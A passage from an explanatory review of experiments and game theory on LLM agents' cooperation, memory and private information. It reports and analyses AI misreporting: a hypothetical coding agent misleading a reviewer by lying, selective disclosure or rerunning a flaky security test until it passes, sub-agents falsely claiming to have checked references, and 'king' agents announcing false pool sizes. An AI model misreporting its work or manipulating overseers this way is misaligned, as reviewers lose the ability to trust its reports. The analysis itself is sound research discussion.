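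The Qwen agents gave less when they saw individual contributions, but this result doesn't carry over directly to sellers. Fish's GPT-4 agents saw each individual price and kept prices high, partly out of concern about price wars. The difference may be partly because a seller can respond directly to a rival's price cut, whereas a contributor who withholds tokens punishes the whole group. The models and prompts also differed. The sellers carried written plans from one period to the next, while the contributors gave a number and a reason of at most 12 words. Ilami and Heydari suggest repeating a few of their games with a second model, which would help separate these explanations.

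## What agents remember about one another

An agent can respond to a partner's past moves only if they are still in its context, so whoever writes the software decides what each agent remembers.

The word "memory" covers at least four things. The simplest is history length, the number of past rounds an agent can still read. An agent may also write summaries for itself, which can leave things out or get them wrong. Reputation is a record of how an agent treated others, which a new partner can consult before the two first interact. One agent may also hold a record that the other lacks, for example if A can read the last sixty rounds and B only the last two.

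### What a single round is enough for

Agents that remember nothing about earlier play cannot reciprocate. *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* points out that players without memory can only use unconditional strategies, such as cooperating with a fixed probability, so a partner who defects now loses nothing later. This assumes that the context contains no other trace of earlier play, such as a running total of the agent's score, which would be enough to reveal a defection. An agent without memory can still cooperate unconditionally.

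An agent that remembers only the previous round can play tit for tat, grim trigger or win-stay lose-shift. Grim trigger needs no longer memory because an agent that cooperates only after mutual cooperation will never cooperate again once somebody defects. Win-stay lose-shift repeats a move that earned a high payoff and switches otherwise. According to *Memory-two zero-determinant strategies in repeated games*, all three can form cooperative equilibria in the prisoner's dilemma.

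Remembering more than one round may bring no further advantage. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, considered a player X with a fixed strategy that depends only on the last round. They proved that an opponent Y with a long memory can do no better against X than one that also remembers a single round. Let $x$ and $y$ be the players' next moves, $h_1$ the last round and $h$ everything before it. Since X's move depends only on $h_1$,

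$$\Pr(x,y\mid h_1,h)=\Pr(x\mid h_1)\,\Pr(y\mid h_1,h).$$

Averaging over the older histories that can precede $h_1$ gives

$$\Pr(x,y\mid h_1)=\Pr(x\mid h_1)\,\Pr(y\mid h_1),\qquad \Pr(y\mid h_1)=\sum_h \Pr(y\mid h_1,h)\,\Pr(h\mid h_1).$$

The last expression is a strategy that depends on only one round. If Y switched to it, every combination of moves would occur as often as before in the long run, so neither player's average payoff would change.

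Suppose X plays tit for tat and Y defects every fourth round. Y can do this by remembering the last two rounds and defecting only if both players cooperated in both. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, Y earns 5 when it defects, 0 when X retaliates, and 3 in each of the other two rounds, an average of 2.75. If Y instead remembers only the last round, defects half the time after mutual cooperation, and cooperates otherwise, it still averages 2.75.

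The player with the short memory can even exploit the other. In one of Press and Dyson's strategies, that player, X, cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after only X cooperated, 7/26 after only Y cooperated, and 0 after mutual defection. Whatever Y does, X's average payoff then exceeds 1, the payoff for mutual defection, by three times as much as Y's does. Y does best by always cooperating, which earns Y 1.91 and X 3.73, and Y could not earn more by remembering more of the game.

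The theorem assumes that two players repeat the same game indefinitely and that X never changes its strategy. Because it compares long-run averages, it ignores the rounds Y spends learning what X is doing, when a longer memory could help. The conclusion can fail with several opponents, where *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) found that optimised strategies with longer memory can outperform those that remember only one round.

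The theorem also doesn't apply when both players have long memories, as is common among language-model agents. There is no theoretical reason to expect harm in that case. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, describe strategies that respond to an opponent's last $n$ moves and sustain cooperation in equilibrium even if the opponent remembers more. *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation* extends the analysis to larger groups and finds that long memories help players cooperate.

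### Reputation among strangers

Agents that keep changing partners may never get the chance to respond to how a partner treated them. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, found that such a community can sustain cooperation even when its members rely only on personal experience. Each member cooperates until somebody defects against it, and then defects against everyone it meets. One defection therefore spreads from partner to partner until nobody cooperates, and fear of this collapse deters the first defection.

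Contagion can sustain cooperation only if members are patient and there are no accidents, since a single mistake has the same effect as a deliberate defection. Defection also takes time to spread. If agents meet in pairs, the number of defectors can at most double each round, so a community of 1,000 needs at least ten rounds to collapse. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Sustaining Cooperation* associates contagion with large groups, where people know little about one another's past. In small groups, members can observe an individual's behaviour accurately and punish or exclude that person.

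In Kandori's other solution, each member carries a label that every partner can read, and a fixed rule updates it after each meeting. Someone who defects without cause gets a bad label, and others can defect against that person without getting a bad label themselves. Sufficiently patient players can then sustain any outcome that benefits everybody. The result assumes that the labels are correct and reach every new partner, and Kandori left open how this would happen in practice.

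In 1998, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund worked out how widely such records must circulate. Suppose helping costs the helper $c$ and is worth $b$ to the recipient, and that everyone helps unless they know the recipient to be somebody who refuses. Each helper knows the recipient's record with probability $q$. A member who gives and receives help once earns $b-c$. One who never helps still gets help from those who don't know, for an average of $(1-q)b$. Helping therefore pays if

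$$b-c>(1-q)\,b,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad q>\frac{c}{b}.$$

If helping takes 1 unit from the helper and gives the recipient 5, at least a fifth of helpers must know the recipient's record for cooperation to last. The records also have to be accurate. In Nowak and Sigmund's simplest scheme, every refusal lowers a player's score, so refusing to help a known scrounger damages the refuser's reputation. Kandori's labels avoid this problem, but only because the rule for updating them depends on whom a player defected against.

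### Eighty rounds of history

The players in these theories apply fixed rules to their records. Language models interpret a record as text, and a longer one often makes them less cooperative. In *The Memory Curse*, copies of the same model played each other in repeated games of up to 500 rounds. The researchers tested seven open-weight models at nine history lengths, from 0 to 80 rounds, and ran every combination three times. The prompt put the chance of another round at 99%, far above the threshold for cooperation in all the games, and told the agents to maximise their long-run payoff. The agents had to write out their reasoning before each move.

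The four games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public-goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma. In the trust game, mutual cooperation pays each player 10 and mutual defection pays each 4. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. If the claims differ, both players receive the lower amount, with 2 points added for the lower claimant and 2 subtracted for the higher. Claiming 5 counts as cooperation, though a player who claims 4 when the other claims 5 earns 6.

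The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves in a selection of the 28 combinations of model and game.

| Model and game | 0 rounds | 1 round | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 57.6 | 7.3 |
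| Llama-4-Scout, public goods | 3.8 | 90.0 | 82.6 | 63.1 | 45.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 2.9 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveler's dilemma | 25.9 | 98.3 | 88.9 | 34.7 | 8.0 |

As the theory of reciprocity predicts, a round or two of history usually raised cooperation sharply. Beyond that, more history lowered it in 18 of the 28 combinations. When the history grew from 2 to 80 rounds, cooperation fell by more than 10 percentage points in 16 of these combinations, but by only 3 for Mistral-7B in the trust game. Payoffs fell too. In the trust game, Gemma-3-12B averaged 8.59 points per round with 2 rounds of history and 5.19 with 80.

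Whether cooperation declined depended as much on the game as on the model. Only two of the seven models became less cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma, but six did in the trust game. No model stayed cooperative in all four games.

A long record may be dangerous because it is more likely to contain an accidental defection and takes longer to clear. If two players each defect by accident in 1% of rounds, a record of the last 2 rounds is free of defections 96% of the time, but a record of the last 80 only 20% of the time. After a defection, the short record clears after 2 rounds of cooperation and the long one after 80. Game theorists have long known that players who make mistakes need to forgive. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* reviews the standard remedy, a version of tit for tat that sometimes cooperates after a defection, which stops one mistake from setting off a series of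 retaliations. A short record has a similar effect without requiring the agent to be forgiving.

The ten stable combinations are weaker evidence of resilience than they seem, because in several of them the agents cooperated in every round, so even the longest record contained no defection. *The Memory Curse* reports that some cooperative models mention defection in up to 90% of their reasoning, and interprets this as a sign that they notice bad experiences and override them. But where no agent had defected, those mentions can only have been about defection that might happen.

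### Pairing short memories with long ones

When both agents get a longer history, either could be the one that stops cooperating. The researchers therefore paired an agent that could read 2 rounds of the game's record with a copy that could read 80.

In the trust game, the agent with the long history cooperated less than its short-history partner for all five models tested, by 10 to 28 percentage points. With Gemma-3-12B, the long-history agent cooperated 17.7% of the time and its partner 38.0%. When both agents had short histories, they cooperated 51.2% of the time, so one agent's long memory also reduces its partner's cooperation. The trust game's payoffs depend on a player's role, and the short-history agent always had the same role, which may explain part of the gap between the two agents.

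In the public-goods game, which has no such roles, one GPT-OSS-20B agent with a short history contributed 37.7% of the time, while two with long histories contributed 5.0%. Under the game's rules, those rates imply about 0.86 points per round for the short-history agent and 1.19 for each of the other two. An agent that contributes nothing always gets at least 1 point, so the short-history agent would have scored higher by never contributing.

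*The Memory Curse* describes distrust as contagious in these groups. The results for GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral-7B fit that description, since group cooperation fell as the researchers replaced one and then two short-history agents with long-history ones. The results for Llama-4-Scout don't fit. Its agents contributed 82.6% of the time when all three had short histories, 88.7% when one had a long history, 90.1% when two did, and 45.8% when all three did. Results also varied a lot between runs. Three GPT-OSS-20B agents with long histories contributed 5.2% of the time in the main experiment and 21.2% in this one.

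### A false record of the same length

The length of the prompts alone might cause the decline. To test this, the researchers kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced the older ones with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The next table shows the percentage of cooperative moves in the trust game.

| Model | 2 real rounds only | 80 real rounds | 78 invented rounds and 2 real ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
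| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8 | 6.9 | 97.4 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 45.0 | 2.2 | 87.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2 | 9.5 | 84.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 | 34.8 | 45.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7 | 3.4 | 36.3 |

All five models cooperated more with the invented record, although they had the same number of rounds to read, so prompt length can't explain the collapse. They even cooperated more with the invented record than with only 2 real rounds. A long history therefore encourages cooperation if its contents are good.

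The invented rounds had to make up most of the record for the agents to cooperate often. When the agents saw 40 real rounds and 40 invented ones, Llama-4-Scout cooperated only 11.6% of the time and Gemma-3-12B 10.6%.

In the traveler's dilemma, the researchers compared two invented records, one entirely cooperative and one that mixed mutual cooperation and mutual defection. With 2 real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8% of the time after the cooperative record and 3.1% after the mixed one. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time in both conditions, but this may not show that it can overlook defections, because the mix was based on the moves agents had actually made, and Llama-3.3-70B had almost never defected.

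### Taking away the written reasoning

To test whether writing about the history makes agents react to it more strongly, the researchers also repeated the main experiment with a prompt that asked only for the move. The difference was most striking for Llama-3.3-70B in the trust game with 80 rounds of history, where it cooperated in every round without written reasoning but in only 6.9% of rounds with it.

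For each model, *The Memory Curse* highlights the game with the largest such difference, which exaggerates the overall effect. Averages over all four games, calculated from its published rates, are more informative.

| Models | With reasoning, 2 rounds | With reasoning, 80 rounds | Without, 2 rounds | Without, 80 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All seven | 77% | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| The two GPT-OSS models | 71% | 19% | 74% | 25% |
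| The other five | 80% | 62% | 76% | 75% |

Without written reasoning, the average decline almost disappeared among five of the models, although individual combinations still changed a lot in both directions. The two GPT-OSS models declined nearly as much as before. OpenAI trained them to reason before answering, so they may have done so even when the prompt asked for only a move. If they did, we can learn little about them from the comparison.

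Written reasoning sometimes increased cooperation. With 80 rounds of history, Gemma-3-12B contributed 53.0% of the time in the public-goods game when it wrote out its reasoning and never when it didn't. In the prisoner's dilemma with no history, every model cooperated at least 87% of the time when it gave only a move, and all but one fell below 55% when they had to reason first. Neither group had past moves to reciprocate, so the high rates must reflect unconditional cooperation.

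### Training a model to look ahead

Changing the model can also change how it responds to the same history. The researchers counted words in 378,000 passages of reasoning and found more forward-looking terms, such as "future" and "signal", in the combinations where cooperation had survived. These counts can't show whether forward-looking reasoning sustains cooperation or results from it, because agents stuck in mutual defection have less cooperation to write about.

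They therefore trained Mistral-7B on about 1,750 passages from the public-goods game, chosen for forward-looking reasoning rather than for the final move. With 80 rounds of history, the model's cooperation rose after training from 50.3% to 99.9% in the public-goods game, from 85.3% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game and from 16.6% to 95.9% in the traveler's dilemma. The training passages included none of the last three games. The model's scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding barely changed.

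The experiment shows that training can remove the decline without changing the allowed history. It doesn't show that thinking about the future removed it, since 98% of the passages with this style of reasoning ended in a cooperative move, and the model may simply have learned to cooperate. Because it played only copies of itself, an unconditional cooperator would have scored just as well, and its record would have contained no defections. Matches against an opponent that sometimes defects would show whether the trained model still reciprocates.

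### Memory and assigned personalities

A few lines in the prompt can also change the effect of memory. In *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) placed 100 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash on a two-dimensional plane, a set-up known as a social particle swarm. At each of 500 steps, an agent could move and then played the prisoner's dilemma with everyone within a certain distance, with closer neighbours affecting its payoff more. It could always see its neighbours' current strategies, and it remembered up to three past encounters with each of them.

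In one version, every agent received random scores on five personality traits, including agreeableness and neuroticism. In the other, the prompt contained nothing about personality.

| Past encounters remembered | Cooperation with personalities | Cooperation without personalities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% | 96% |
| 1 | 26% | 83% |
| 2 | 14% | 75% |
| 3 | 8% | 51% |

Memory lowered cooperation whether or not the agents had personalities, but remembering a single encounter lowered it by 64 percentage points with personalities and only 13 without. Hishiki and colleagues suggest that agents with low agreeableness or high neuroticism start the distrust and that memory then spreads it. More agreeable agents cooperated more, with a correlation of 0.55. The evidence comes from one model, with ten runs per memory length for agents with personalities and three for those without. An earlier version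 of the paper also covered a second model, but the revision omits those results pending further validation.

High cooperation without memory is consistent with the theory of reciprocity, because these agents could see who was defecting and move away. This ability may also explain why remembering one encounter reduced cooperation here but usually increased it in *The Memory Curse*, where agents had no information about their partner's behaviour except the history.

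Hishiki and colleagues argue that the model interprets memory more negatively as it gets longer. They used a program to rate the tone of sentences in which agents referred to the past, from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The average dropped from 0.60 without memory to −0.24 with a memory of three encounters. To check that this wasn't just a result of the collapse, they looked at the first 30 steps alone and found a drop from 0.49 to −0.09. However, half the agents started as defectors on average, so a longer memory also contained more early defections, and the agents may have been accurately describing a worse record.

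### Notes on yesterday's traitor

Agents that write their own notes can act on reputations that have little bearing on the present situation. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) had GPT-5.1 agents play Avalon, a game in which a good majority tries to complete missions and a secret evil minority tries to sabotage them. A leader proposes a team for each mission, so players want to know whom they can trust. After each game, the experimenter revealed all the roles. Each agent then assessed its own play and wrote an observation about every other player, and it could read these notes in later games.

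In a series of 50 games among five agents, the agents' notes about one another influenced who got onto teams. Ellawela ranked the players by how many favourable words the others had written about them in the first 20 games. In the remaining games, the top two joined approved teams 150 times and the bottom two 103 times, so the top two joined 45.6% more often. The difference fell to 38% when leaders' picks of themselves were excluded.

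Yet Ellawela assigned the roles at random for every game, so a player who had been good ten times in a row was as likely as anyone else to be evil in the next. Some agents realised this, and in game 35 one warned the others that relying on past games could be a trap. All five agents also ran on the same model, so names with different reputations did not stand for different kinds of player. The favourable words may not have caused the selections either, because a preference for certain names, or for those early in the list, could have produced both.

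Hindsight may also have affected what the notes said. Agents called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he had been good and never after games in which he had been evil. Ellawela concludes that agents form separate impressions of how a player behaves in each role. But the agents already knew Bob's role when they wrote the notes, and might have described the same behaviour differently because of it.

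Notes may still have been useful. In matched sets of 60 games with five to ten players, the evil side won 67% of games when agents kept notes and 80% when they didn't. That difference could plausibly be due to chance.

Evil players could also exploit other players' memory of earlier missions in the same game. They sometimes let early missions succeed, apparently to gain trust before sabotaging a later one. In small samples of six games per reasoning effort level, they did this in five games at medium effort, four at high and none at low. In 76 other five-player games, all at low effort, they did it in 36%.

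### Length, content or interpretation

The false-record test is the cleanest of these experiments, and it suggests that memory affected agents' behavior through its content. Length mattered because it determined how many old defections an agent could still read and for how long. Hishiki's results don't separate content from length, because every extra encounter added both.

How agents interpret the record must also matter, since theory allows players with long memories to cooperate and many of the models did. The effect of interpretation is harder to measure because, in a repeated game, it influences an agent's next move, which then becomes part of the record. Two models given the same length of history soon have different histories, and a small difference in how they respond to the first defection can grow into a large one. The same problem affects comparisons between models with and without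 written reasoning, between the trained and untrained Mistral-7B, and between agents with and without personalities. A better test would give every model the same record, defections included, and compare only the next move. None of the three studies reports such a test for all its models.

The results support the weak form of the claim about information structure, since GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 92.1% to 20.6% when only the number of visible rounds changed. The strong form is hard to reconcile with the results for the larger GPT-OSS-120B, which cooperated in every round of the same game with the same 80-round limit.

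For someone building a system of agents, controlling what the record contains seems more worthwhile than controlling its length. *The Memory Curse* proposes selective forgetting or strategic summaries, but does not test either on its agents. A summary that left out old defections might keep cooperation going after a mistake, but it would also hide a partner that defects on purpose.

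## Private information and manipulation

An agent has private information when it knows something that the agents around it don't. It can exploit this information by lying, but also in other ways, such as leaving out facts. For example, a summary that omits a partner's defections can mislead its reader even if every statement in it is true.

Suppose a coding agent wants a reviewer to approve a program that has passed a speed test and failed a security test. If the agent writes that the program passed both, it is lying. If it reports only the speed test, it is disclosing selectively, and if it doesn't mention testing at all, it is withholding. All three are manipulation if they lead the reviewer to approve a program it would not have approved had it known both results. Withholding information without gaining from it is a different problem. The agent persuades honestly if it reports both results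 and argues, correctly, that the security fault can't matter because the program never goes online.

In a harder case, every statement is true and nothing seems to be missing. Suppose a security test is unreliable, so that a sound program passes 95% of the time and a faulty one 30%. The agent runs the test until the program passes, up to ten times, and then writes, "I ran the security test and the program passed." A reviewer who started with even odds and assumes a single run will be 76% sure that the program is sound. But 97% of faulty programs would pass at least once in ten runs, so a reviewer who knew about the reruns would be only 51% sure.

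If the agent did this to get its program approved, it manipulated the reviewer, even though everything it said was true. The reviewer was mistaken about how the agent chose which result to show it. Checking whether each statement is true is therefore not enough to detect manipulation, because it also matters whether the listener knows how the speaker chose what to say.

### Messages that nobody can check

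Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't itself change the sender's payoff and the receiver can't check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that when a sender and receiver want slightly different things, the sender in equilibrium divides the possible states into intervals and reports, in effect, only which interval contains the true state.

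Suppose a specialist agent knows what share $m$ of the available computing time a job needs, where $m$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A manager agent decides what share $y$ to allocate. The manager wants $y=m$, but the specialist wants $y=m+b$, where the bias $b$ is 1/20. Each agent's loss is the square of the difference between $y$ and the share it wants.

The manager can't rely on exact reports. If the manager believed them, the specialist would add 1/20 to every figure. A manager who expected this would subtract 1/20, and the specialist would then add more. Vaguer messages can be credible because the specialist can exaggerate only by moving up a whole category, which may get it far more time than it wants.

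A manager who learns only that $m$ lies between $m_{i-1}$ and $m_i$ does best to allocate the midpoint. If the need is exactly at the boundary $m_i$, the specialist must be indifferent between the messages on either side, so its preferred share $m_i+b$ must lie halfway between the two midpoints. This gives

$$m_{i+1}-m_i=(m_i-m_{i-1})+4b.$$

Each interval is longer than the one below it by $4b$. For $p$ intervals to add up to 1, the shortest must have length

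$$\frac1p-2b(p-1).$$

With $b=1/20$, this is 0.13 for three intervals and −0.05 for four, so the specialist can send at most three distinguishable messages. In *Cheap Talk*, Dean (2017) derives the same limit for the mirror-image case, in which the receiver wants more than the sender.

| Message | Actual need | Manager allocates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Small" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| "Medium" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
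| "Large" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

Messages become less precise as the sender's bias grows, and at a bias of 1/4 or more they convey no information. Dean also notes that there is always an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores everything the sender says. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found incorrect statements in the original proof but confirmed the theorem.

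Information is lost here because the specialist picks its message after learning the state and the manager can't check the message. This hurts the specialist too, since its expected loss is about 0.018 with three messages but would be 0.0025 if it could commit to reporting $m$ exactly. Even an agent that would like to exaggerate can therefore gain from having its reports checked.

### Evidence that the sender designs

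In Bayesian persuasion, which is information design with a single receiver, the sender commits in advance to what it will find out and report. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants the correct verdict, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses the investigation, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and the law requires him to report its full outcome.

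If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, the judge acquits everyone without an investigation and convicts only those 30 after one that always reveals the truth. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminating result then means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts 60.

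No other investigation can produce more convictions, because the judge's belief in guilt after the investigation must average the 30% she started with. If she convicts with probability $c$ and is at least 50% sure of guilt each time she convicts, then $0.5c\le0.3$, so $c$ can't exceed 0.6.

The judge knows exactly how the investigation works, and her beliefs are accurate, but she reaches the correct verdict for only 70 defendants out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone. This is honest persuasion by the definition above, since the prosecutor hides nothing he has learned. Even honest persuasion can leave the listener no better off when the speaker decides what to investigate.

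The prosecutor's success depends on commitment. If he could alter the result after seeing it, he would always report guilt, and the judge would ignore his reports. Kamenica (2019) notes that the outcome is the same if the sender publicly chooses how much to learn, sees the findings privately, and then decides which provable facts to reveal.

### Silence as bad news

In a third kind of model, senders may withhold information but can't lie, because the receiver can verify whatever they disclose. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this approach to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom.

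Suppose several software agents sell a service, and each has an audited quality score that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Each seller wants buyers to think its quality is as high as possible, and it can either show its score or say nothing. If all sellers said nothing, buyers would assume an average of 50, so every seller with more than 50 would show its score. Buyers would then assume that silent sellers average 25, so those above 25 would show theirs too. This continues until buyers assume that any silent seller has a score of 0. Economists call this unravelling, and it leads sellers to reveal their scores even though nobody requires them to.

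Unravelling requires buyers who can check a score and know that the seller has one. If half the sellers have no score and can't prove it, buyers can't tell them apart from sellers hiding a low score. Sellers with scores below about 41 can then stay silent, and buyers will reasonably treat any silent seller as if its score were about 41. Teams of language-model agents often have this problem, because a manager may be unable to tell whether a sub-agent left out a fact or never had it in its context.

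We can use the courtroom example to compare the three models. Suppose the prosecutor in the first two rows of this table already knows whether the defendant is guilty.

| What the prosecutor can do | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Say anything, prove nothing | 0% | 70% |
| Prove guilt if it is true, or stay silent | 30% | 100% |
| Choose an investigation in advance and report its result | 60% | 70% |

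The players, their payoffs and the share of guilty defendants are the same throughout. So for ideally rational players, changing what each one can learn and check is enough to move the conviction rate from 0% to 60%.

### One agent working for another

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the economics of delegation to language-model systems. A principal delegates a task to an agent that knows things the principal doesn't. The agent has a hidden type if it has private information about itself, such as its skill or goals, before the principal hires it. It takes a hidden action if the principal can't observe what it does afterwards. Economists call the resulting problems adverse selection and moral hazard, respectively.

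For example, a supervising agent asks a sub-agent to check the 40 references in a document, and the sub-agent replies that all 40 are correct. The supervisor may not know whether the sub-agent's model is good at checking references, which is part of the sub-agent's type. It also may not know whether the sub-agent opened all 40 sources, which is a hidden action.

Rauba and colleagues give three reasons why such gaps arise. What a sub-agent has read stays in its own context, one can't read from its parameters how it will behave, and it may show only some of its reasoning, or none. They add that the gaps are harmless as long as sub-agents report truthfully and want what the principal wants.

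Rauba and colleagues give a numerical example in which an employer can't see whether a miner works hard. Hard work yields $2,000 of gold with probability 2/3 and $500 otherwise, while shirking reverses these odds. The miner's utility from a wage $w$ is $\sqrt w$, and working hard lowers his utility by 10. They calculate that a $100 bonus for a good find would make him work hard and raise the employer's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433.

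This seems to be a mistake. Hard work raises the miner's chance of the bonus by only one third, so he will work hard only if

$$\tfrac13\sqrt w\ \ge\ 10,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad w\ge 900.$$

With a $900 bonus, the employer's expected profit is $900, so the employer would do better to pay nothing and accept the shirking. If the employer could observe effort, a $100 wage for hard work would be enough, and profit would rise to $1,400. The case for monitoring is therefore stronger in the corrected example than in the original, since monitoring is worth up to $400 to the employer, who gains nothing from the bonus. Monitoring may also suit software agents better, since it isn't obvious what would serve as a bonus for a language model.

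### A king who announces the size of the pool

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested what happens when one member of a group has more information and power than the rest. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Each normally takes between $0 and $30 per round, and what remains doubles, up to $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses and the game ends. An agent's payoff each round is a third of what it took plus a quarter of what the group left in the pool.

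If each agent takes $15 from a full pool, the pool recovers completely and each earns 20 per round. An agent that takes one dollar more gains a third of a point and loses a quarter of a point, so each agent always has a small incentive to take more.

Borah ran four versions of the game, adapted from an experiment with people, on eleven models with five runs each. The table combines the results for all the models.

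| Version | Position of the fourth agent | Runs that lasted 12 rounds, out of 55 | Average rounds survived |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citizens | Same as the others | 52 | 11.7 |
| Boss | Moves last, after seeing what each of the others took | 36 | 9.5 |
| King | As the boss, but may take everything that is left | 15 | 5.0 |
| Announcing king | As the king, but also tells the others how large the pool is | 7 | 3.7 |

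The boss can take no more than anyone else, and its only advantage is seeing the workers' choices before making its own. Yet 16 fewer runs survived with a boss than with equal citizens. This loss involved no deception, since the boss couldn't send messages. Removing the boss's $30 limit reduced the number of surviving runs by another 21, although it didn't change what anyone could observe. The boss's power over the pool therefore did at least as much damage as its information advantage.

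In the last version, the peasants no longer see the true size of the pool. The king sees it and announces a figure, which may be false. In the six models whose announcements Borah analysed, kings announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. Five of the six mostly understated the pool, which gives peasants a reason to take less and so leave more for the king.

Some of the results fit this explanation. GPT-5 peasants took more than their sustainable share in 64% of decisions when they could see the pool and in 29% when they relied on the king's figure, while the king's rate rose from 70% to 100%. But GPT-4o peasants became greedier in the last version, so the kings' understatements didn't always have this effect.

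Misreporting had less effect on the pool's survival. For the same six models, average survival fell from 4.5 to 3.8 rounds, which could easily be due to chance ($p=0.34$). Kings took a larger share of the remaining pool, 65% compared with 56%, and this increase was statistically significant. Borah concludes that misreporting mainly changes how the agents divide a collapsing pool. That may be too general, because the test left out Gemini 3.1 Flash, whose groups always survived 12 rounds under an ordinary king and only 3 under an announcing one. However, its five runs were nearly identical, so they are closer to one observation than to five.

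Many kings also lowered their own scores. One GPT-4o-mini king took $72 of the $78 left in the pool, which earned it 25.5 points and ended the game. If everyone had shown restraint, it would have earned 20 points per round, or 240 over 12 rounds. The prompts gave a payoff formula for the current month and didn't tell agents to maximise their total, so some kings may have treated each month separately. Either way, this is poor evidence that kings were skilfully exploiting what they knew.

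### Influence that carries no information

Language models can also change their behaviour in response to messages that contain no information about the state of the world. *Beyond Vibe Decision Theory*, presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, tested models on games whose framing conflicted with explicit strategic advice. Cooperative advice in a competitive setting shifted cooperation by up to 34%, compared with up to 2% for competitive advice in a cooperative setting. A travel funding request on Manifund, *support for research on presenting full paper at aamas 2026*, describes an extended version that covers the prisoner's dilemma and public-goods games and finds that robustness depends on the model.

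These are the largest shifts, so typical ones may be smaller. The gap between the largest shifts may also reflect how cooperative the models were before they received any advice. If the gap is real, it benefits a group that already cooperates. But an adviser could exploit the same susceptibility in a competitor by recommending cooperation and then defecting.

None of the three models of communication explains this effect. A rational player would ignore advice that revealed nothing about the game or the other players, just as the manager ignores a specialist whose bias is too large. Rhetoric poses a similar problem. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, 2026) found that arguments emphasising credibility or logic can sway an agent's judgment, depending on the context. Two groups with the same information could therefore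 reach different decisions because one had a more persuasive writer.

### Does unequal information cause manipulation?

Agents with unequal information don't always have a reason to manipulate one another. In one of Dean's examples, each villager privately knows what it would cost them to join a hunt. Each cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and slightly more than 1. A hunt brings each villager a benefit of 1, but only if everyone joins. Without communication, nobody hunts. If the villagers first say whether they are willing to join, those with costs of at most 1 can truthfully say yes, and everyone hunts if all say yes. With four villagers and costs of up to 1.1, the hunt takes place 68% of the time.

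Nobody can check these announcements, but an agent gains nothing by lying. Falsely saying no would cancel a hunt the agent wants, and falsely saying yes could only lead to a hunt it would rather skip. Manipulation requires a conflict of interest as well as unequal information, which is also why the specialist with no bias can report exactly.

Unequal information can also do harm without manipulation. Suppose sellers know the quality of their services, buyers don't, and quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. A service of quality $q$ is worth $q$ to its seller and $1.5q$ to a buyer, so both could gain from every sale. But at any price $p$ up to 100, only sellers with quality below $p$ will sell. Their average quality is $p/2$, which is worth only $0.75p$ to buyers, so nobody buys. At higher prices every seller would sell, but the average service is worth only 75 to buyers,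 so the market collapses even though nobody has said anything false.

Models misreported private information at a high rate in Borah's experiment, but the king's prompt permitted this. It stated that the announced value did not need to match the true one, and asked the king to explain its strategy for the announcement. The peasants' prompt warned them that the figure might be false. The experiment therefore shows that most models will misreport when they have explicit permission and something to gain, but not how often they would do so without that permission.

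Borah also had two people classify samples of the agents' reasoning as prosocial or individualistic. The share of prosocial reasoning among GPT-4o kings dropped from 90% to 50% once they could misreport, and every other model's kings became more self-interested too. Borah suggests that simply being able to deceive changes how a king sees its situation. This would be a causal effect, but each figure rests on about ten passages, and the prompts changed along with the option to misreport. A fairer test would leave out the sentence about permission and compare kings who must announce the true figure with kings who are free to choose.

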